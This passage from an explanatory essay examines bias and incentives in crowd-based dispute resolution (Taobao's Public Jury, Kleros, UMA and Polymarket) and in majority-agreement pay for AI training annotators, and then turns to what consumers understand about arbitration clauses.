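Seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 6 points. Since about 40 percent of all votes went to sellers, a seller juror was about a tenth more likely than a buyer juror to vote for the seller.

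One weakness is that jurors could skip cases, and Taobao kept no record of when they did. If seller jurors skipped cases that looked bad for sellers, the sellers who did vote might differ from the buyers in ways the regression does not account for. Taobao's managers told the researchers that skipping was rare. The researchers also sorted cases by their first five votes and counted the sellers among the sixth and seventh voters. Sellers made up about 16 percent of these voters in cases leaning strongly to the buyer and 15 percent in cases leaning strongly to the seller. If jurors were choosing cases that favoured their own side, the second figure should have been higher.

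The gap was wider when the evidence was less clear. Among the later voters, it was 3.3 points when the first three jurors agreed and about 4.5 points when they split two to one.

Telling jurors how their cases had ended also widened the gap. Jurors who saw their own side lose more often than they thought it should became more partisan the next time they voted. For example, a buyer juror might vote for the seller in four of ten cases, then learn that the majority did so in six, a mismatch of 20 points. An increase of one standard deviation in this mismatch (about 20 points) raised the gap by about 6 points, more than the average gap. An institution that plans to improve its human reviewers by showing them how often the AI or their colleagues disagreed with them should test whether this feedback has the same effect.

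### Novices and veterans

Jurors with no experience had a gap of 23 points. At the experience level of the median vote, the gap was 95 percent smaller, at little more than one point. But the median vote came from a much more experienced juror than the median juror. Half of all votes came from people with at least 133,547 experience points, who had judged more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had about 141 experience points and had decided three of the disputes in the study. By the researchers' formula, a juror at that level would still have a gap of about 14 points.

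Some of the decline may have come from biased jurors losing interest and leaving. To separate this from learning, the researchers followed the same jurors over time and found that the gap still shrank as the jurors gained experience. This evidence is weaker than the main result. Under the 7-vote rule alone, the change could be distinguished from chance only when the researchers excluded people who had voted on just a few days.

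As seller jurors gained experience, they voted for buyers more often. Buyer jurors also moved slightly towards buyers over the full period, so the gap between the groups closed because sellers moved further. Seller jurors may have learned to be impartial, or they may have absorbed the views of a jury on which buyers outnumbered them four to one. Either change could narrow the gap, so measuring the gap can't show which occurred.

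### Why a larger jury doesn't remove a shared bias

Larger juries are better at cancelling out random mistakes. One juror might misread a date and another might overlook a photograph, but jurors seldom all make the same mistake. If each juror independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority on a jury of 13 will be right 77 percent of the time, and the majority on a jury of 31 will be right 87 percent of the time.

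A bias that jurors share, however, has more effect in a larger panel. Suppose an unbiased juror would be equally likely to vote for either side, but every juror leans towards the buyer and so votes for the seller with a probability of 46 percent instead of 50. The seller's chance of winning is then 46 percent with one juror, about 38 percent with 13 and about 33 percent with 31, because the larger the panel, the more closely its result follows the average lean.

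| Jurors on the panel | Chance of a correct result if each juror is right 60% of the time | Seller's chance in an even case if every juror leans 4 points to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 46% |
| 13 (first to 7) | 77% | 38% |
| 31 (first to 16) | 87% | 33% |
| 801 | over 99% | 1% |

Taobao has used panels as large as the one in the last row. Liu reports that it experimented with 800 to 1,000 jurors for hard questions of market policy. In one case, the jurors voted to remove a Chinese baby-bottle brand that was legally registered but had a name very close to that of a Japanese brand. A panel of that size almost eliminates the effect of luck, but in a balanced case, a slight leaning shared by all the jurors practically decides the result.

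An AI can increase the buyers' advantage in even cases. Suppose it learns from thousands of these cases, of which sellers won 38 percent. If its developer trains it to name the likelier winner, it will name the buyer every time. It would agree with the panels in 62 percent of cases, the highest rate possible, but sellers would win none. The developer could avoid this by having the AI report a probability and sending cases near 50 percent to people.

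Real Taobao panels were less lopsided than the example, since they included some sellers and most cases weren't close. To estimate how often bias changed a result, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days of the jury at 1,000 cases a day, with jurors joining, gaining experience and leaving much as they did on Taobao. They didn't know which group was biased, so they tried both. When only seller jurors were biased, the bias changed the outcome of 0.3 percent of cases. When only buyer jurors were biased, it changed 2.2 percent, because buyers cast most of the votes. This is rounded to "no more than 2%" in the study's abstract. With a larger share of close cases, the figure rose to 3.1 percent.

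These proportions are small, and a platform could reasonably accept them. But across the 618,329 disputes in the data, the higher of the two main estimates implies that about 13,000 sellers gave a refund because of who was on the jury.

### A small group casts most of the votes

A fairly small group of regulars did most of the Public Jury's judging. Of its 155,520 jurors, the most active 10 percent cast more than 90 percent of the votes. The top 1 percent, about 1,550 people, cast more than 70 percent, an average of at least 2,800 votes each.

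A model trained on these votes would therefore mostly learn how 1,550 people decide disputes. That may be fine, since these regulars were also the most experienced jurors and had the smallest gap between buyers and sellers. But the model would reproduce any habits they shared as though the whole community had endorsed them. The regulars were also less representative than other jurors. Buyers cast 79 percent of the votes at the lowest of Taobao's eight experience levels and 93 percent at the highest.

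The developer could weight jurors equally rather than votes. The training data would then represent the membership much better but be more biased, since half the jurors were at or below the level where the gap was still about 14 points. Any weighting involves this choice between a representative jury and a practised one. A developer should at least record who cast each vote, so that they can choose the weighting deliberately.

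Veterans also responded faster, so they tended to vote earlier. Under the 7-vote rule, the first juror in a case had on average about 243,000 experience points, the seventh 118,000 and the thirteenth 76,000. Lopsided cases ended after seven or eight votes, nearly all from veterans. In cases that went to 7–6, the thirteenth juror cast the deciding vote and tended to be the least experienced on the panel.

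In the simulation, raising the threshold from 7 votes to 16 increased the average number of votes per case from 8 to 19, but reduced the effect of bias by only 5 percent if sellers were the biased group and 17 percent if buyers were. The extra jurors were mostly newer ones. Doubling recruitment made things worse, because new jurors vote eagerly for a few days, crowd out the veterans and then mostly leave.

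One proposed remedy is to send close cases to experienced jurors. Five jurors vote first. If they split three to two, as they did in about 18 percent of simulated cases, only jurors with at least 54,600 points may cast the remaining votes. This cut the effect of buyer bias by 41 percent and of seller bias by 71 percent without adding votes. Newer jurors also need practice, so a second version reserves cases for them when the first five jurors agree. It reduced bias almost as much and produced slightly more experienced jurors by the end.

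Both versions worked in a simulation, but it assumed that experience reduces bias, so they could still do less well in a live trial. The principle carries over easily to a hybrid adjudicator, which could send its least certain cases to its best reviewers. Those reviewers' decisions would supply most of the training examples for hard cases, where the model has most to learn. The adjudicator would also need a reliable way to recognize close cases. On Taobao, these were the cases where jurors disagreed, but a model can be confident even when it is wrong.

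### No one knew the correct outcomes

The Taobao study measures one kind of bias but doesn't show how often the jury was right. The researchers had the votes, but neither the evidence nor an independent record of who deserved to win. The jury was faster than Taobao's staff, but it may have been better or worse at judging, because the researchers had no staff decisions on the same disputes. Few parties appealed, which could mean that the others were satisfied or only that they had given up.

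The researchers used agreement with the majority of the other jurors on a case as a proxy for accuracy. Jurors agreed with that majority about 76 percent of the time, and going from no experience to the experience level of the median vote raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. The researchers think the increase probably reflects better judgment, because jurors earned nothing for agreeing. That is a fair argument, but people who have judged 10,000 cases under the same rules may also come to share mistakes.

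Calling the gap between novice buyers and sellers "bias" assumes that it doesn't come from differences in knowledge. A seller juror may know that a certain kind of dent usually happens in the post, or that buyers of a certain product often damage it themselves. If so, part of the gap reflects knowledge that the buyers lacked, and it could shrink as they gained experience. The researchers showed that the two groups judged the same evidence differently, but they couldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

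Taobao withdrew these disputes from the jury anyway. After complaints from sellers, including some about buyer bias, the department that supplied the disputes began sending fewer in January 2018 and stopped in February. In those two months, the average gap between how seller and buyer jurors voted was too small to detect, but the few sellers still voting were unusually experienced, and the gap reappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. A jury can lose one side's confidence even when the measured effect of bias on outcomes is small, and Taobao's sellers could not see the measurements.

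### Xianyu and Meituan

Other Chinese platforms have adopted the jury model. Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, set up its own jury in 2017, and Liu says it now uses the Public Jury frequently. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* describes panels of 17 volunteers on Xianyu.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, collected 6,000 real disputes decided by panels of 17. The platform was probably Xianyu, given the panel size and the worn goods in the paper's examples. Sellers won 62.6 percent of the disputes, almost the reverse of the result on Taobao. The paper suggests that sellers know the rules better and so keep better evidence. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers, but more evidence didn't bring more wins. Sellers may also win more often because the goods are second-hand, and a buyer can hardly complain about wear that the listing disclosed. A model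 trained on Taobao's votes would predict too many wins for buyers in these cases.

These panels are also much slower. Sun and colleagues report that assembling the volunteers for a dispute typically takes several days, about as long as Taobao's staff needed to decide one. Taobao's 73 minutes depended on having thousands of regulars ready to vote.

Meituan, a food delivery company, asks its jury whether a customer's bad review of a restaurant should appear on the restaurant's page, a question closer to eBay India's. When a restaurant appeals, jurors see the review, the order, the delivery time, the restaurant's defence and any messages between the two sides. According to Sixth Tone, the majority decides if more than 11 people vote, while Meituan decides if there is a tie or fewer than 11 take part. Jurors must have a verified account, have made a purchase in the past three months and pass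 five mock cases. They get no money but may receive coupons. More than 6 million people have registered, most of them college students.

Meituan's jurors must have bought something recently, so they are all customers. Some may also run restaurants, but nobody can repeat the Taobao comparison unless Meituan records which ones do. If customers tend to side with other customers, every panel will have that bias, and it won't show up as disagreement between groups. Couriers, who are often responsible for a late or spilled meal, have no say in the process.

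Some users doubt that jurors take the work seriously. One told Sixth Tone that people vote for whichever side is funnier, or react to the parties' tone. Another, Li Yunyi, often felt that she was guessing what the majority would think instead of using her own judgment, even though she wasn't paid to match the majority.

Platforms have reasons to keep juries that are unrelated to the quality of their decisions. A talk announced in Fudan University's *Lecture of the Department of Information Management and Business Intelligence (May 19)* (2026) reports that users of a second-hand platform who served as jurors later traded 19 percent more than similar users who didn't. The researchers attribute this mainly to what jurors learn from the cases they see. Replacing the jurors with an AI trained on their votes would speed up decisions but end this benefit and the supply of new votes.

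## What happens when jurors are paid to match the majority?

Taobao could reward its jurors with points however they voted, because it had thousands of regulars who would judge for almost nothing. Anonymous strangers who work for money need a different arrangement. Suppose a platform pays each juror $10 per vote, and a juror values the effort of reading the file at $4. A juror who reads the file comes out $6 ahead, while one who tosses a coin keeps the whole $10 and, being anonymous, risks nothing. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) starts from this problem. Since a flat fee lets jurors vote at random, the payment has to depend on how they vote.

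Kleros cannot pay jurors for correct votes because it has no independent record of who was right. Instead, it pays them for coherent votes, meaning votes that match the final majority.

### How Kleros chooses and pays jurors

Kleros runs on the Ethereum blockchain and began settling disputes in 2019. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), a design for a similar system on another blockchain, summarises how it works. Prospective jurors deposit Kleros's own token, PNK, in one of several specialised courts. For each dispute, the software draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to their deposits, and one juror can hold several votes on the same panel. This weighting stops people from packing a jury with fake accounts, because splitting 1,000 tokens among a thousand accounts gives the same total chance of selection as keeping them in one.

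Jurors vote in two stages. Each juror first publishes a code that software computes from their vote and a random string, called a salt. Nobody can work out the vote from the code. Once the voting period ends, jurors reveal their votes and salts, and the software checks them against the codes. This prevents jurors from copying each other's votes or changing their own. The option with the most votes wins, and the jurors who chose it share the fees and the tokens that the others lose. If someone appeals to a larger panel, everyone's payment depends on the final ruling.

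### The focal-point argument

Kleros expects jurors who are paid to match the majority to find the truth. It bases this on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate when they can't talk. *Guessing Is Not Judging*, a critique of Kleros by the Oxford lawyers Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel, illustrates the idea with two people who will receive $1,000 if they meet in New York the next day without arranging a time or place. Many people would go to Times Square at noon, because they would expect the other person to think of it too. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

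Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applied the idea to factual questions in a design called SchellingCoin. In Schuh's notation, a voter who holds *h* tokens gains δ*h* for choosing the most common answer and loses δ*h* for choosing another. If δ is 1 percent, a voter with 500 tokens gains or loses 5. Suppose the question is whether a parcel arrived on Tuesday. The voters don't consult each other, but each can look up the tracking record and expects the others to do the same. A voter has no reason to expect the others to lie, so the true answer is the safest one to give.

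Most of Kleros's cases are less clear than that. Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative who defends the system in *Kleros*, compares them to deciding whether a chicken should win a beauty pageant rather than how much it weighs. Each Kleros court has a written policy that is supposed to give jurors a shared standard. If the policy in the headphones dispute said that "new" excludes all visible wear, every juror would know what to expect from the others. Without such a policy, a juror might vote for a refund simply because buyers usually get one.

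### A juror who disagrees with the panel

In a hypothetical panel of three, each juror gains 10 tokens for voting with the majority and loses 20 otherwise. One juror has read the file and believes A is right, but thinks each of the other two has an independent 80% chance of choosing B.

If the juror votes A, they lose only when both colleagues vote B, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The average result is 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 20 = −9.2 tokens. If the juror votes B, they lose only when both colleagues vote A, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The average result is then 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = +8.8 tokens. Voting for the answer they believe in costs this juror 18 tokens on average. (Dividing the losers' tokens among the winners, as Kleros does, would raise both averages by 3.2 and leave the gap at 18.)

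The juror's own opinion doesn't affect the calculation. The better vote is the one they think each colleague is more likely to choose, so it changes at a probability of 0.5, whatever the reward or penalty. Raising the loss from 20 tokens to 200 would give the juror even more reason to vote B.

A juror who finds one answer obvious will usually assume that the others do too, and so will expect to earn more by voting honestly. Honesty and payment conflict when a juror thinks they have noticed something the others will miss, perhaps because only they opened the last photograph. The panel needs that juror's vote most, because it could correct a mistake, but the payment rule penalises it.

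### What the theory predicts

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach model a jury whose members care only about their pay minus their effort. With no effort, a juror has an even chance of reading the case correctly. For a "well-informed" juror, the chance rises with effort *x*, for example as 1 − e^(−x)/2, so one unit of effort raises it to 82 percent. For a "misinformed" juror, it falls as e^(−x)/2, as it might for someone who studies a contract with a mistaken idea of the law. Jurors don't know which type they are.

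How hard a juror works depends on *Q*, the extra payment they expect for voting for the correct answer instead of the other one, measured in the same units as effort. With the example functions, a well-informed juror makes no effort until *Q* exceeds 2. Above that, their effort is ln(*Q*/2) and their accuracy is 1 − 1/*Q*. The juror is right two-thirds of the time when *Q* is 3 and 90 percent of the time when *Q* is 10, so each further increase in pay raises accuracy by less.

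But *Q* depends on what the other jurors do. If none of them reads the file, their votes are coin tosses, *Q* is zero and a juror earns nothing extra by reading it. A jury in which nobody makes any effort is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that no juror can gain by changing only their own behaviour. No payment based on the share of matching votes can remove this equilibrium. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also prove that every equilibrium has a mirror image, in which jurors work just as hard and earn the same but vote against what they find. If jurors in the original equilibrium are usually right, jurors in its mirror image are wrong equally often.

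Real jurors are unlikely to vote against what they find in every case, but they could plausibly do so in some. Suppose a court's past results show that buyers win whenever they complain loudly. A new juror who finds good evidence for the seller in a case with a loud buyer can see from those results that voting for the seller would lose money. The juror learns to vote for loud buyers instead, which gives the next juror one more result pointing the same way.

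Simulations showed which equilibrium jurors would settle into. The 100 jurors started at one unit of effort, voted honestly at first, and then responded to each other's votes for 50 rounds. When the reward for a majority vote was below about 2.5, the results were mostly random. Above that, the jury was nearly always right if most jurors were well-informed and nearly always wrong if most were misinformed. If the jurors made little effort at the start, the results stayed random even with a reward of 3.

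Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also calculated the cheapest payments that would sustain a chosen share of correct votes. Payments designed for 75 percent correct votes failed when about half the jurors were well-informed, because they paid too little near a tie to keep jurors reading the case. Payments designed to guarantee at least a given share did much better, and worked for every target when more than three-quarters of the jurors were well-informed.

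In this model, paying jurors to match the majority amplifies whatever competence they already have. This helps Kleros if its jurors understand their cases. We can't tell from the votes alone whether they do, because a jury of confidently mistaken people agrees as much as a jury of experts.

### A bribe that the briber never pays

In January 2015 Buterin described the P + epsilon attack, a way to corrupt a jury of this kind at almost no cost. P is the payment a juror would get for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra. An attacker who wants B to win promises each juror that if they vote B and B loses, the attacker will cover their loss and pay them slightly more than they would have earned by voting A. With the rewards from the earlier example, the bribe is 31 tokens: 20 to cover the juror's loss, 10 to match what a vote for A would have earned, and one extra.

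| Juror's vote | Result if A wins | Result if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −20 |
| B, without the offer | −20 | +10 |
| B, with the offer | +11 | +10 |

The offer makes B the better vote whatever the other jurors do. If all three jurors vote for B, it wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker only has to prove that they could pay, for example by locking tokens in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met. For a panel of three, 31 tokens are enough, because if B loses, at most one juror voted for it.

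Secret voting doesn't stop this attack. Schuh points out that a juror can give the attacker their vote and salt, which anyone can check against the published code. Kleros reports that it added a tool for greater voting privacy in 2025, but hiding votes helps against bribery only if jurors can't prove how they voted.

Appeals are a better defence because the attacker would also have to bribe a larger panel and, as Sharma notes, can't know in advance who will be on it. Some jurors will also refuse a bribe because they care about the result. Schuh advises anyone using such a jury to send it only disputes worth less than the cheapest way to control it costs, whether that is bribing jurors or buying a majority of the stake.

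### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also score jurors against each other but are designed not to reward agreement they could have reached without reading the file. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one version in 2013. It measures how often two jurors agree on the same case, then subtracts how often their votes match on different cases.

Suppose buyers deserve to win 80 percent of disputes, and a lazy juror always votes for the buyer. This juror agrees with a careful colleague who never makes a mistake 80 percent of the time on the same case. Their votes on different cases also agree 80 percent of the time, so the difference is zero and the lazy juror earns nothing. Two careful jurors always agree on the same case, but their votes on different cases agree only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so they are paid for the difference of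 32 points. Under the earlier rule, which paid 10 tokens for a match and took 20 for a miss, a lazy juror sitting with two careful colleagues would gain an average of 4 tokens a case without opening a file.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule defeats lazy voting, but it doesn't correct shared mistakes. If the jurors all side with whoever writes better English, their votes will match more often on the same case than across different cases, and they will earn money for it under the rule. The rule also works only with jurors who judge many cases.

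Kleros jurors currently risk the same amount in an easy case as in a hard one. In 2025, Kleros's research team, led by William George, studied rules that would reduce this risk when signals from other jurors' evaluations suggest that a case is unclear. According to Kleros's annual update, the results suggest that the system would stay secure and be fairer to cautious jurors, and developers could add such rules to the new version of its court. The update doesn't give a formula.

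If a lower stake cut the loss in an unclear case from 20 tokens to 5 in the earlier example, the juror who believes in A would gain 0.4 tokens on average by voting A and 9.4 by voting B. The juror would no longer expect to lose money by voting honestly, but would still expect to earn 9 tokens more by voting B, compared with 18 more under the original stake.

### UMA and Polymarket

Kleros mostly settles small disputes. Much more money depends on UMA, whose token holders settle disputed bets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on yes-or-no questions about the news. After the event, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. Anyone who disagrees can post a counter-bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket's documentation. A first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to UMA's token holders, who debate it on the chat service Discord for a day or two and then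 vote for about 48 hours.

Like Kleros, UMA takes tokens from voters on the losing side and gives them to the winners. But instead of drawing a jury, it lets every holder who stakes tokens vote, with one vote per token. The reward figures in Lee's *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a June 2026 proposal on UMA's forum, imply that holders had staked roughly 20 million tokens. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), published by Barron's in May, reported a price of 51 cents per token, which would value that stake at about $10 million. An outsider who bought and staked slightly more tokens than that could outvote all existing stakers combined, although such a large purchase would drive up the price.

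The bets are often much bigger. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace. If the $345 million counts every trade, as such figures usually do, it overstates what an attacker could win. Even so, it is hard to see how a vote backed by $10 million could secure bets this large. Polymarket is far above the limit Schuh recommends.

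By Schuh's account, a holder with about 25 percent of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market in March 2025. Bettors were wagering on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April, and the market paid out on "yes" although the two governments had announced no agreement. A holder that large needs only about a third of the remaining votes to reach a majority. The payment rule makes those votes easier to get, because others who see how the large holder is voting have a financial reason to follow.

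Voters changed sides in a March 2026 market on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that a voter with roughly 10 percent of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord, and the odds of "yes" rose to 96.5 percent without fresh news. Polymarket then posted a clarification that there was no consensus among credible reports. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to "no".

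The switch looks like voters following whoever seemed most likely to lead the majority, as the focal-point theory would predict. But Polymarket instructs voters to take its clarifications into account, so a conscientious voter might also have switched. We can't tell from the votes how many people changed their minds about the question and how many only changed their prediction of the majority.

### Voters who bet on the outcome

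Many UMA voters have money at stake beyond their tokens. Devor checked a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found that 36 had voters with live bets on the result. In all 36, those voters voted for the side they had bet on. The same month, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). According to a summary in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), at least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and about one dispute in five had at least one voter with a direct financial stake.

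One in five is much lower than Devor's 36 in 50. The difference could come from the periods studied or the ways of linking voters to bettors. A matching vote also doesn't prove that the bet influenced it, since someone who believes the answer is "yes" would both bet on "yes" and vote for it. A voter known as Scout, whom the voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, defended voting on questions one has bet on by saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People who follow a subject closely enough to judge it may indeed also bet on it.

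Still, a bet can easily outweigh the penalty for an incoherent vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a trader in a June 2026 market who had bet $19,610 for a payout of about $200,000. Someone with that position and 1 percent of UMA's staked tokens, worth about $100,000, would gain more from winning the bet than they would lose if UMA took their whole stake. The temptation is weaker when a single vote is unlikely to change the result, but a large holder can also influence others by announcing their vote.

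Bloomberg's analysis, which covered the longest period, found that nine wallets cast roughly half of all the tokens used in Polymarket votes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. More than 6,400 addresses took part, and the nine were almost always on the winning side, according to Coinlive's summary. Wallets with half the votes will usually win whether they are right or not, so this record doesn't show whether their owners are unusually good at finding the right answer. A voter who wants to avoid penalties can copy them. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* also argues that the payment rule in practice rewards voters for following the largest bloc.

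UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes of people with bets "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". His claim covers the direct effect of those votes, but not any influence these voters may have had on others. Polymarket replied that the penalties discourage false votes whatever bets a voter holds, and that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past year. That low rate is reassuring about Polymarket as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well UMA decides the disputes it receives. Polymarket had 230 disputed contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

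### What UMA and Polymarket have changed

The main reform so far limits who may propose an answer. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a 2025 change that lets only approved addresses make proposals, though anyone can still dispute them. Inexperienced users had been proposing answers too early, which could delay a market by up to four days. The new rule should reduce needless disputes, but it does not change the token vote.

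Lee's proposal would cut voters' annual rewards from 20.7 percent of their stake to 15.1 percent. When a voter called the penalties for missed votes unreasonably high, Lee replied that the system is meant to make "sitting out costly rather than to make voting lucrative", and suggested a separate proposal to lower the penalties for missed and incorrect votes. Voters would then lose less for honest dissent, but they would also lose less for voting for their own bets, so the penalty can't solve both problems.

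Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA, and Kalshi, a rival, decides disputes itself. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

A company that decides disputes in-house has conflicts of interest, as eBay did, but the parties know who made the decision. Polymarket's current arrangement makes this less clear. The company leaves the decision to UMA, but it issues clarifications that can determine the vote, and it once refunded traders because it thought UMA had got the answer wrong.

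### Are the voters guessing or judging?

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel argue that decisions by Kleros and UMA are not arbitral awards, which would mean that winners couldn't enforce them under the New York Convention. They argue that a Kleros juror is guessing, even when the guess is correct, because the juror tries to predict what other jurors will choose. An arbitrator instead looks for the best-justified answer under the applicable rules.

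They also doubt that focal points lead to the truth. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually have settled, so most disputes that reach a jury have no focal point. When there is one, it may be a popular prejudice or a lazy compromise, which they call "phony focal points".

The first of these arguments goes too far. People also contest obvious cases, hoping to delay payment or wear down the other side, and tens of millions of eBay's disputes a year came from bidders who hadn't paid. The argument fits UMA better, since nearly all of Polymarket's markets close without a vote and those that remain are often ambiguous. In the June dispute, the market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy had sold some between 26 and 31 May but disclosed it on 1 June. Polymarket told voters that a confirmation after the deadline didn't count, while traders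 on the other side argued that the market should go by the date of the sale. A UMA voter can do well by voting for whichever reading Polymarket favours, whereas an arbitrator would have to choose between the two and give reasons.

Sharma's defence of Kleros answers an earlier critic, Jinzhe Tan, but addresses many of the same objections. Sharma argues that jurors do deliberate, because they can publish their analysis and argue in group chats, and that court policies direct them to agreed standards. Sharma also says that judges and arbitrators have financial motives too, and that critics have produced no sound evidence that Kleros's verdicts are worse than theirs.

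That last point is fair, and it applies to both sides. Kleros had resolved 1,365 disputes when Sharma wrote, but that number doesn't show how many were decided correctly. The point about deliberation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the defence, because Sharma lists independent thinking among the conditions for a crowd to outperform experts. A group chat lets jurors test arguments, but it also lets them find out which way the majority is leaning, as UMA's voters do on Discord.

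Paying jurors to match the majority rewards them for guessing how others will vote when they expect the majority to disagree with them. But the payment rule alone doesn't determine whether jurors guess or judge. Some surely read the file, form a view and vote for it without calculating anything. Others guess even without payment, as Li Yunyi did on Meituan's jury.

An experiment could measure how often jurors vote against their own beliefs to match the majority. Researchers would give the same files to jurors on a flat fee and to jurors paid for matching the majority, and include some cases with a known answer that most people get wrong. Each juror would vote, then privately record what they believed and what they expected the others to choose. If the jurors paid for matching voted against their beliefs more often, the payment rule would be leading them to guess the majority's vote. Tan proposed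 comparing the two kinds of jury, and Sharma agreed that the idea should be seriously considered.

### The same incentive for people who train AI

Companies that train AI models hire annotators to label text or choose the better of two answers. These companies also often lack a correct answer to check against, so they use agreement between annotators to measure quality. Amazon's documentation for Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, describes a review policy called SimplePlurality. A customer gives each item to several workers, and the software scores each worker on how often they gave the most common answer. The customer can have the software reject the work of anyone who scores too low, and workers aren't paid for rejected work.

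This is Kleros's rule without the deposit. With three workers on an item and the same expectations as in the earlier example, a worker will match the majority 36 percent of the time by answering A and 96 percent of the time by answering B. A worker who believes A is correct therefore has the same reason to choose B as the juror did.

Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy when a question has a right answer. In their 2011 paper *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested a range of incentives on online workers analysing content. Workers gave more accurate answers when the researchers combined payment with a request to think about how their peers would respond. Most other incentives had weak effects. This supports the focal-point argument, but accuracy also varied a good deal with the difficulty of the task.

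The result may not carry over to matters of judgment. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American dialect as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. If the customer pays for agreement, annotators must match the most common view to be paid, so a worker who recognises the dialect as harmless could lose money by saying so.

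In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report selecting annotators partly by how closely their rankings of the model's answers matched the researchers' own. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. A project needs some way to exclude careless workers, and selecting people for agreement is milder than docking their pay for disagreement. But it can also exclude careful people who see things differently.

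Suppose 100 reviewers compare two draft decisions in the headphones case. Privately, 55 prefer the short one and 45 the long one, but they all expect most people to choose the long one. If they were paid a flat fee and voted honestly, the short draft would win 55 to 45. If the developer paid them for matching the majority, all 100 might choose the long one. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to rate longer decisions higher with high confidence, because the votes would show no disagreement.

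An arbitral institution could create the same problem without paying anyone in tokens. If it assigned more cases to arbitrators who often agreed with their colleagues or with the AI's draft, an arbitrator who wanted work would have a reason to agree. To avoid this, it could score reviewers only on test cases with planted errors, where it knows the answer, and pay them a fixed fee for the rest. It could also have each reviewer record their own view before seeing anyone else's, and train the AI on those views.

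## When have the parties consented?

Jurors on Taobao and Kleros are volunteers. The parties whose disputes they decide have also agreed to the process, at least legally, but legal agreement can be more or less informed and voluntary. Someone who accepted a bank's terms three years ago may not know that they gave up the right to sue. By contrast, a contractor who opts in to the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has already seen the claim and could have refused.

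| Arrangement | What the parties know when they agree | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration clause in standard terms | Nothing about the dispute, which hasn't happened yet | The customer, by going elsewhere or sometimes by opting out in time |
| Choice between staff and jury (Taobao) | The dispute and the evidence | Whoever makes the choice can avoid the jury |
| Joint opt-in (AI Arbitrator) | The dispute and the procedure | Either side |
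| Decision that binds only if the consumer accepts it | The consumer knows the result; the company knows only the scheme it joined | The consumer |

### What customers know about arbitration clauses

Many American companies require customers to agree in advance that a private arbitrator will decide any dispute. Customers usually also give up the right to a jury trial and the right to join a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint.

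Sommers (2024), in *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements*, surveyed 1,075 American adults, balanced to match the census on age, gender, region and ethnicity. Sommers showed them Chase Bank's 28-page account agreement, with the bank's name removed, and asked them to read it as they would any contract. Half moved on within 33 seconds. The arbitration clause alone is more than 1,500 words long and takes about five minutes to read.

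Sommers then asked participants to list up to five things they remembered. Only 27 people, or 2.5 percent, mentioned arbitration. "Annual fee" came up 122 times, although the contract contained no such term.

Next, they imagined that a data breach at the bank had cost them thousands of dollars. Fifty-six percent wrongly thought the contract let them take the bank to court, 48 percent that it gave them a right to a jury, and 60 percent that it let them join a class action. Sommers then told them to assume that the arbitrator's decision was final and that the arbitrator had made a legal mistake. Sixty-two percent still believed they could appeal to another arbitrator. Five of the 946 people answered all five questions about their rights correctly. Each question had three possible answers, so about four people would have done so by guessing blindly.

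People taking a survey have no money at stake and may skim more than real customers do. But skimming can't explain their answers about appeals, since Sommers had just told them the decision was final. Clearer or bolder clauses might therefore help less than their advocates hope.

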